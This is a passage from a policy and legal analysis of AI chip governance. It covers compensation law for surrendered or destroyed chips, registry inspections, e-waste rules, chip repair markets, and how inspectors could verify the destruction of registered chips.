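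But the loss must be total, and the Supreme Court has said that a 95% loss isn't enough. If the university could sell its chips to a licensed data centre, it would have to rely on *Penn Central*. Losing a particular export market probably wouldn't help its claim either. When ATF revoked a company's permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia, the Federal Circuit found no taking. The government would probably win a case about switched-off chips, though its position would be weaker than in a case about registration.

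### Surrender or destruction

If the government took the university's chips and ran them in its own data centre, it would almost certainly have to pay for them under *Horne*.

Ordering owners to destroy their chips without compensation is harder to defend. The government's best Supreme Court precedent is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), which let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees carrying a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. A government that believed AI chips could contribute to a catastrophe would argue that it was also preventing harm to others.

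The university would answer that it uses its chips to design medicines and translate texts. The Court distinguished *Horne* from an earlier case about chemicals by observing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." An H100 is harder to classify because whether it is dangerous depends on what it computes and how many other chips it works with, so it is a poor fit for police-power cases about diseased trees or machine guns.

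The government couldn't use the argument that won *McCutchen* either, because no law banned possession of H100s when the university bought them. According to FindLaw, the Federal Circuit relied on a very specific ban, defined by how a device works, and distinguished it from a broad law that merely authorises an agency to regulate in future.

A chip owner would therefore have a better case than a bump-stock owner had in 2021, but the result is uncertain. It might also depend on whether a state or the federal government gave the order. A state in the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, could rely on that court's decision, but the Court of Federal Claims doesn't have to follow it in a suit against the federal government.

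Giving owners alternatives would strengthen the government's position, as it did in California, but not every alternative suits chips. Letting the university sell its servers abroad would reduce its claim for compensation but defeat the purpose of the programme. Once approved monitoring hardware exists, letting the university fit it and keep the servers would reduce the claim and still serve that purpose.

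Smugglers would probably not be compensated, because governments can generally seize contraband without paying. Honest owners can also go uncompensated. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let a state confiscate a car without compensating a woman whose husband had used it for a crime without her knowledge. A company that unknowingly bought smuggled chips might have to recover its money from the dealer.

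### Searches, records and trade secrets

Even when a government owes no compensation for a rule, the Constitution limits how officials can check that owners follow it. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The ruling did not affect the separate requirement that hotels keep the records.

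A chip regulator could comply with *Patel* by giving owners a short time to object before they had to show their records. Courts allow surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, of which the Supreme Court has named only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards. Congress might argue that large licensed data centres belong on that list, but the argument would be much weaker for chips in a university basement. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials get a warrant when an owner refuses an inspection, and a law implementing a chip treaty could do the same.

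Holders of smuggled chips have a separate defence, because the Fifth Amendment also protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction over an unregistered sawn-off shotgun because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress responded by restricting the use of registration details in prosecutions. Companies don't have this right, so the defence would matter mainly to individuals with a few chips.

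How many chips a cloud company owns and where it keeps them may be trade secrets, and trade secrets can be property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that pesticide makers had to submit to the government. The Supreme Court ruled that publishing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after Congress changed the promise had no such protection, because they knew the conditions and received a valuable licence in return.

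A registry could therefore collect such information in confidence with little legal risk, but the government might have to compensate owners if it later published the information. Leaving out a promise of confidentiality would lower that risk but give owners more reason to fear registration. Courts might also block a law that let the government publish the information from the start, as a federal appeals court did in 2002 with a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes.

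### How much would an owner receive?

Compensation is usually the property's market value at the time of the taking. Slide Fire claims that its bump stocks were worth $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million to $102 million in total. The middle estimate of an H100's resale value is $25,000, so the university's 64 would be worth $1.6 million. That is a third less than the $2.4 million the university might want in a voluntary buyback.

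A court wouldn't compensate owners for consequential business losses, such as disrupted research or a cloud company's lost customers. But owners could use a chip's expected rent as evidence of its market value. In the middle case, the remaining income had a present value of $33,700. The two sides' experts could therefore disagree by $8,700 per chip, or $8.7 billion for a million chips.

The valuation date matters because chips usually lose value quickly. Suppose Congress passes a law in January 2027 that requires owners to surrender H100s a year later, and their price falls by a quarter in between. The university would get $1.6 million if the court used the earlier date and $1.2 million if it used the later one. For a million chips, the difference would be $6.25 billion. The later date would favour owners if a shortage raised prices, as one did in 2026.

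The normal rule points to the later date, since the owners would still have their chips until then. But the law itself could distort the market in the meantime, because few people would pay full price for a chip they would soon have to surrender. Courts generally ignore any fall in a property's value caused by the government's own project. They also ignore increases caused by speculation about what the government will pay, so a dealer couldn't profit by bidding up H100s after the announcement.

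If the government took chips only temporarily, it would normally owe their rental value. Taking the university's 64 chips for a year would cost about $1 million, assuming the same rent, running costs and 80% usage as for the buyback.

The university might not receive all of the compensation. A federal agency may be entitled to a share of the servers' value, depending on the terms of the university's research grants. Lenders can also have claims when chips are collateral.

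Payment can take years. Owners had to get rid of their bump stocks by March 2019, and in June 2026 Smith was still deciding which claims could proceed. Owners who win usually receive interest, but a small company that needed the money to replace its servers might go out of business before it was paid.

### Europe and foreign investors

Under European law, compensation is more a matter of degree. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, including those of companies. It distinguishes between depriving owners of property and controlling how they use it. Either kind of measure must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, without placing an excessive burden on any one owner.

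If a German university had to surrender its chips, the state would normally have to pay an amount reasonably related to their value, though sometimes less than the full market price. A rule on where the university could run its chips would count as control of use. Courts would then consider compensation, the length of any transition period and the availability of an approved site when deciding whether the rule fairly balanced the public interest against the university's property rights. A requirement to register the chips should easily pass that test.

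Britain banned most handguns in 1997 after a school shooting, and paid for the guns that people surrendered. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), a gun distributor complained that it had received nothing for the business it lost. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint as unfounded. A cloud company that received a fair price for its chips would probably also struggle to win compensation for lost business.

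Foreign owners may also be able to take a government to international arbitration, which many investment treaties allow if the government expropriates their investments without full compensation. Arbitrators often accept that a non-discriminatory rule made in good faith to protect the public isn't expropriation. In 2016, for example, Philip Morris lost a case against Uruguay's restrictions on cigarette packaging. But a chip rule aimed only at owners from certain countries would be easier to challenge, unless the treaty had an exception for national security.

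Investment treaties generally protect only investments inside the country that made the rule. When the United States closed its border to Canadian cattle because of mad cow disease, ranchers whose herds were in Canada brought a claim under the North American trade agreement and lost in 2008. A Malaysian cloud company would face the same obstacle if an American export rule reduced the value of chips it already had in Malaysia.

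A treaty limiting AI wouldn't exempt the US government from the Fifth Amendment, because treaties can't override constitutional rights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. In the United States, owners could try to recover some of those costs from the government.

### Paying when the law doesn't require it

A government may have good reason to pay owners even when the law doesn't require it. Canada's constitution doesn't guarantee compensation for property, but the Canadian government is paying gun owners. Payment can make owners more willing to come forward, and a published price can spare both sides years of litigation. These arguments are strongest for small owners, since the largest companies can afford to wait for a court to decide what the government owes them.

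Governments can also avoid paying compensation by exempting what people already own. Smith notes that Congress did this with machine guns in 1986, partly for this reason. The same exemption for chips would leave all those already sold outside the policy.

*McCutchen* suggests a cheaper approach for chips that haven't been sold yet. Congress could pass a law now stating that any AI chip sold after a certain date may later have to move to a licensed data centre or be surrendered. Buyers would know this and could offer less. The law would have to describe the chips and duties precisely, and it still might not defeat every claim for compensation. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a case about land, the Supreme Court ruled that buying property after a restriction takes effect doesn't automatically prevent the new owner from challenging it. The law wouldn't cover the university's H100s or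 other chips sold before that date, because their owners could say they had no warning.

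## What happens to discarded chips, and can their destruction be verified?

Many AI chips still work when their owners discard them, and repair shops can fix some of the rest. Inspectors could verify a chip's destruction quite cheaply by checking its identity and watching it go into a shredder. Existing laws don't require this, because they deal with the hazardous materials in old electronics or the data stored on them.

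### From the rack to the smelter

Suppose the university replaces its eight H100 servers and gives the old ones to a disposal firm. The firm starts by removing the data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes three ways to do this. "Clearing" overwrites the data with ordinary commands. "Purging" makes the data unrecoverable even in a well-equipped laboratory, but usually leaves the device usable. "Destroying" makes the data unrecoverable and the device unusable.

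Nearly all the university's data is on the servers' storage drives, since an H100's memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The medical researchers could therefore have every drive shredded and still let the firm sell the chips.

Next, the firm sorts the hardware. According to *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images for testing software that recognises data-centre parts, every route from reuse to disposal starts with recognising the part, grading its condition and reading its identifier. Disposal firms that already do this could report the identifiers to a chip registry with little extra work.

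Working servers usually go to a new owner. Faulty ones may be repaired or stripped for parts, and whatever can't be sold goes to a shredder and then a smelter. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum among the metals in AI circuit boards, along with hazardous substances such as lead and cadmium. Smelters recover the copper and precious metals, but the silicon is lost.

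The metal in a chip is worth very little compared with a working chip. The Global E-waste Monitor (2024), a United Nations report, values the recoverable materials in the world's undocumented electronic waste at $62 billion, or about $1.30 per kilogram. The university's eight servers weigh about a tonne, so at that rate they contain about $1,300 of materials. Server boards are richer in gold than most e-waste, but even ten times that value would be less than 1% of the $1.6 million that the chips might fetch second-hand. Owners who shred working hardware generally do it for reasons other than the metal, and *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, says that worries about data still lead some operators to destroy servers they could have refurbished.

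### Retired chips that still compute

Broken chips can be repaired and returned to service. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025) describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair Nvidia chips, mainly H100s, which the United States bars from sale there. One company said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month. At those rates, the two companies could return 8,400 chips a year to service, enough to fill more than 1,000 servers.

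A repair costs the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800, and an H100 resells for about $25,000, so most successful repairs are worth paying for. Nvidia can't legally service these chips in China. The growth of the repair business suggests that using them without Nvidia's support is practical, although a company spokesperson told Reuters it was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

Repairers can also take replacement parts from dead machines. In 2023, workshops in China removed the processors and memory from Nvidia gaming cards and put them on new circuit boards designed for AI servers. An H100's memory is harder to reuse separately because it sits in the same package as the processor. But a workshop with the right equipment could move the whole package to another board, so destroying only the board may not destroy the chip.

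People still buy very old chips. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a 70-billion-parameter language model on second-hand V100s, which date from 2017 and cost about $60 each. The earlier cohort model assumes that the last chip leaves service after eight years, but some V100s have already been in service longer than that.

At $60 each, old V100s are also a cheap way to buy computing power. About eight match the peak speed of one H100, so a buyer could get 16 H100-equivalents for roughly $7,700, although servers and electricity would cost much more. The memory limit in the MIRI draft agreement would apply before the buyer reached that total, because 80 basic V100s, with 16 gigabytes each, reach the limit of 1,280 gigabytes while providing only about ten H100-equivalents.

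### How much waste does AI produce?

The Global E-waste Monitor estimates that the world generated 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, based on past sales and how long each type of equipment usually lasts. It projects 82 million tonnes for 2030. According to official records, recyclers properly collected and processed 22.3% of the 2022 total. The other 77.7% is undocumented and includes equipment that went to informal recyclers or was exported as used goods.

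*E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang et al., 2024) projects that generative AI will produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of e-waste between 2020 and 2030. Wang and colleagues modelled several rates of growth in AI servers and estimated how much hardware would reach the end of its life. The figures cover processors, storage and power systems, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*. Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, says in the same article that the method is valid and the data are the best publicly available.

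IET's *Generative AI technology is creating a growing e-waste problem, study warns* puts annual e-waste from generative AI at 2,600 tonnes in 2023, rising to as much as 2.5 million tonnes. The upper figure is only about 3% of all the e-waste projected for 2030. It depends on how quickly companies replace their servers, and the high rents for old H100s in 2026 suggest that many will keep old servers longer than expected. Wang and colleagues warn that restrictions on chip imports could increase the waste, because a country that can't buy the fastest chips may need more servers to do the same work.

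E-waste statistics are of little use for tracking chips because they measure weight. The servers for a cluster of 100,000 H100s weigh around 1,600 tonnes, or less than 0.003% of the world's e-waste in 2022. A European waste handler cited in *Expert Assessment* reuses or recycles 81% of the mass of the servers it collects. Steel cases, cables and heat sinks alone could account for that 81%, so the figure doesn't show what happened to the processors.

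### What do existing rules record?

The Basel Convention regulates international shipments of waste. Since January 2025, a country that exports any electronic waste has had to notify the importing country and get its written consent first. The convention's secretariat says this applies to hazardous e-waste (entry A1181) and all other e-waste (entry Y49). A document must accompany each shipment to the place of disposal. If an exporter ships waste illegally, its country must generally ensure that the exporter takes it back.

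A working H100 sold for reuse usually isn't waste, so waste rules don't apply to it. Whether a broken one counts as waste depends on national law, since some countries treat equipment sent for repair as waste and others don't. A broken H100 could therefore be waste when it leaves Malaysia but used equipment when it reaches a repair shop abroad.

The United States isn't a party to the Basel Convention, and members may trade waste with non-members only under a separate agreement. In *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025*, the Recycled Materials Association expected this to significantly restrict American exports of electronic scrap. A dealer could still export the university's working servers as used equipment, subject to export controls.

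The European Union has added the Basel changes to its law on waste shipments. The European Commission says the changes should encourage proper treatment and help stop illegal shipments. A separate EU law on electronic waste makes producers pay for collection and recycling, and sets collection targets by weight. Anyone exporting used equipment may have to show that it works, with a test record that names the type of item. This record comes closer to what a chip regulator needs, but it doesn't have to match a particular chip to a registry.

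American guidance on data disposal does use serial numbers. The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard recommends a certificate that records the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method of sanitisation, and who checked the result. NIST says the final version, published that September, mostly refers readers to other standards for technical methods. The certificate still lists the serial number, according to *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, Connolly's article for the data-erasure company Blancco.

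| Rule | What it is meant to control | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention | Shipments of waste between countries | Type and quantity of waste |
| EU electronic-waste law | Collection and treatment | Weight by category |
| US sanitisation guidance | Data left on devices | Serial number and method |
| MIRI draft agreement | Computing capacity | Destruction of an identified chip |

A disposal firm could adapt the American certificate for chips. Under the data guidance, wiping a device and selling it is a good result, but a regulator trying to remove computing capacity would need the certificate to show that the chip can't compute again.

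### Why count a broken chip as working?

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, every chip that leaves service would count as working until the international body certifies its destruction, even if it is broken. The draft would also forbid governments to destroy chips without oversight, but it leaves the approved methods to an annex that hasn't been written.

The rule prevents a simple fraud, in which an owner puts the label from a working H100 on a dead one, has the dead one shredded and receives a destruction certificate for the working chip. The owner can then secretly keep or sell the working chip.

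The draft also counts the dead chip, so the registry still lists one H100 after the shredding. The owner has to produce that H100, but the only chip left is the one the certificate records as destroyed. If owners could simply write off dead chips, nobody would ask the owner to produce the remaining chip.

This works only for chips on the registry. A cheat could buy an undeclared, broken H100 from a repair shop and have it shredded in place of a declared one. Inspectors therefore need a way to confirm a chip's identity without relying on its label.

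### From the rack to the certificate

The best time to check a chip's identity is before anyone removes it from the server. If the chip still works, it can sign the registry's random number with its secret key, as in a location check. An inspector can then seal the server, photograph the markings on the processor package and check them against the photographs at the shredder. A dead chip can't sign the number, so the inspector has to rely on its markings, earlier photographs and maintenance records. Dead chips therefore deserve closer checks, even though they look less important.

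A driver or warehouse worker could swap working chips for dead ones between the data centre and the shredder. Numbered seals and a count at each handover would make this harder. Bringing a mobile shredder to the data centre would avoid the journey, which could make sense at large sites. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if tracking fails before devices reach the place of destruction, the certificates show only which devices arrived. They can't show that an owner sent everything it should have.

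The shredder has to break the processor itself, because cutting off the connectors or drilling through the circuit board leaves the processor intact. An H100's processor is a piece of silicon nearly three centimetres across, and a fragment of it can't do the chip's work. A Blackwell chip has two large pieces of silicon, and the shredder has to break both.

Destroying computing capacity is easier than destroying data. A small fragment of a storage chip may still hold readable information, so the US National Security Agency requires solid-state drives to be reduced to pieces no larger than two millimetres. Breaking a processor into pieces of about a centimetre would probably be enough to destroy its computing capacity, and the metal would be easier to recover from pieces that size. Inspectors would still have to examine the pieces. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a shredder that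 runs normally but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows.

If checking and shredding each chip took two minutes, the university's 64 would take a little over two hours. A million would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 inspectors. If two inspectors had to be present, each costing $250,000 a year, verification would cost about $10 per chip. The two-minute figure is an assumption, and travel would make small batches more expensive. But verification could cost ten times as much and still be under 1% of an H100's resale value.

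Inspectors' workload would grow in the 2030s. In the earlier cohort model, about 23 million H100-equivalents leave service during 2030 and 2031. If most were Blackwells, about 4.6 million chips would leave service each year, requiring about 180 inspectors working in pairs.

Inspectors could save time by checking a random sample and filming the rest. As with registry inspections, about 230 checks would usually be enough to catch an owner who had substituted 1% of the chips in a large batch. Sampling wouldn't suit a small batch like the university's 64 chips, where one missing chip would be more than 1% of the total and checking them all would be quick.

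The certificate should give the chip's serial number, how the inspector confirmed it, the seal numbers, the method of destruction, the place and time, and the names of the witnesses. The registry should close an entry only when the witnesses report the destruction themselves. Otherwise, an owner could forge a certificate or submit the same one twice.

### What chemical weapons inspectors could and couldn't confirm

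The strongest precedent for verified destruction is the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 7 July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023) confirmed that its members had irreversibly destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The OPCW says it observed the destruction of every country's declared stockpile. Its inspectors stayed at destruction plants while the plants were running, checked weapons on arrival and followed them through the process.

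Chips should be much easier to destroy than chemical weapons. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, though the Chemical Weapons Convention's original deadline was 2007. The delay was partly because burning or neutralising nerve agents near people's homes is dangerous and unpopular. Circuit boards can be shredded with ordinary industrial equipment. Chips also have individual serial numbers, which makes substitution easier to detect than with a liquid in a tank.

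Inspectors can certify the destruction only of what a government has declared. Syria declared a chemical weapons stockpile in 2013, and the OPCW verified its destruction. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The certificates for the declared stockpile could be accurate even if Syria still had other chemical weapons. A country could likewise shred a million old H100s in front of inspectors and keep 100,000 others in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

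### Reuse or destruction?

*E-Waste-Bench*, citing Wang and colleagues, reports that using servers for one more year would avoid 62% of projected AI e-waste in the fastest-growth case, and reusing their parts would avoid 42%. These savings depend on old servers being used instead of new ones. During a shortage like the one in 2026, a buyer may want both, in which case keeping the old server in use delays its disposal but doesn't reduce the number of new servers made.

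The climate case for reuse is also weaker than it first appears, because older chips use more electricity to do the same work. *DumpsterCluster* argues that keeping old chips in use spreads their manufacturing emissions over more years and reduces demand for new ones. But eight V100s draw about 3.5 kilowatts, including their server, to match the peak speed of an H100 that draws 1.3. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the V100s would emit about 21 kg more a day. Nvidia estimates that making a board of eight H100s emits about 1.3 tonnes, or 164 kg per chip. Even if including the rest of the server tripled that figure, the lower electricity use would offset the emissions from making an H100 in less than a month.

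That comparison suits training, which depends heavily on how fast a chip calculates. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure fewer than four V100s match an H100. The H100 would then take about five months to make up for its manufacture. Old chips also make more sense where electricity is clean or they sit idle most of the time.

The economic case for reuse is clearer. Shredding a million working H100s would destroy equipment worth about $25 billion second-hand. Much of the loss would fall on buyers who can't afford new machines, such as small companies and universities in poorer countries.

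Supervised reuse would avoid some of that loss. A licensed refurbisher could wipe the drives, test each chip and sell it only to a registered buyer. That would probably be enough for a government mainly trying to stop smuggling. Under a treaty that capped training, the buyer would also have to run the chips in a monitored data centre.

Governments could relax the MIRI draft's ban on salvaging parts in the same way. Fans, power supplies and cases don't need the same protection as processors, and the draft lets the international body authorise exceptions. A general exception for harmless parts would let recyclers reuse most of the university's tonne of equipment while inspectors watched them shred the 64 processors. Working processors could also go to monitored sites as spares, provided the registry recorded their new location.

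Arms control offers precedents for both outcomes. The Chemical Weapons Convention let members convert some former weapons plants to peaceful use under inspection. They converted 23 of the 97 declared production facilities and destroyed the other 74. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because it named the warships that countries had to scrap. The treaty also let countries convert some of these ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The negotiators allowed the conversions before anyone knew how powerful carriers would become, and regulators who let old chips remain in use would face similar uncertainty about future algorithms.

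Price is a reason to treat old and recent chips differently. Matching one H100's peak computing speed takes about eight V100s, which cost about $480 in total at $60 each. A government could therefore buy and destroy that much computing speed for about a fiftieth of an H100's resale value, and it would also remove the chips that use the most electricity for their speed. H100s are better suited to supervised reuse while they still have buyers, and could be destroyed once monitoring them costs more than they are worth.
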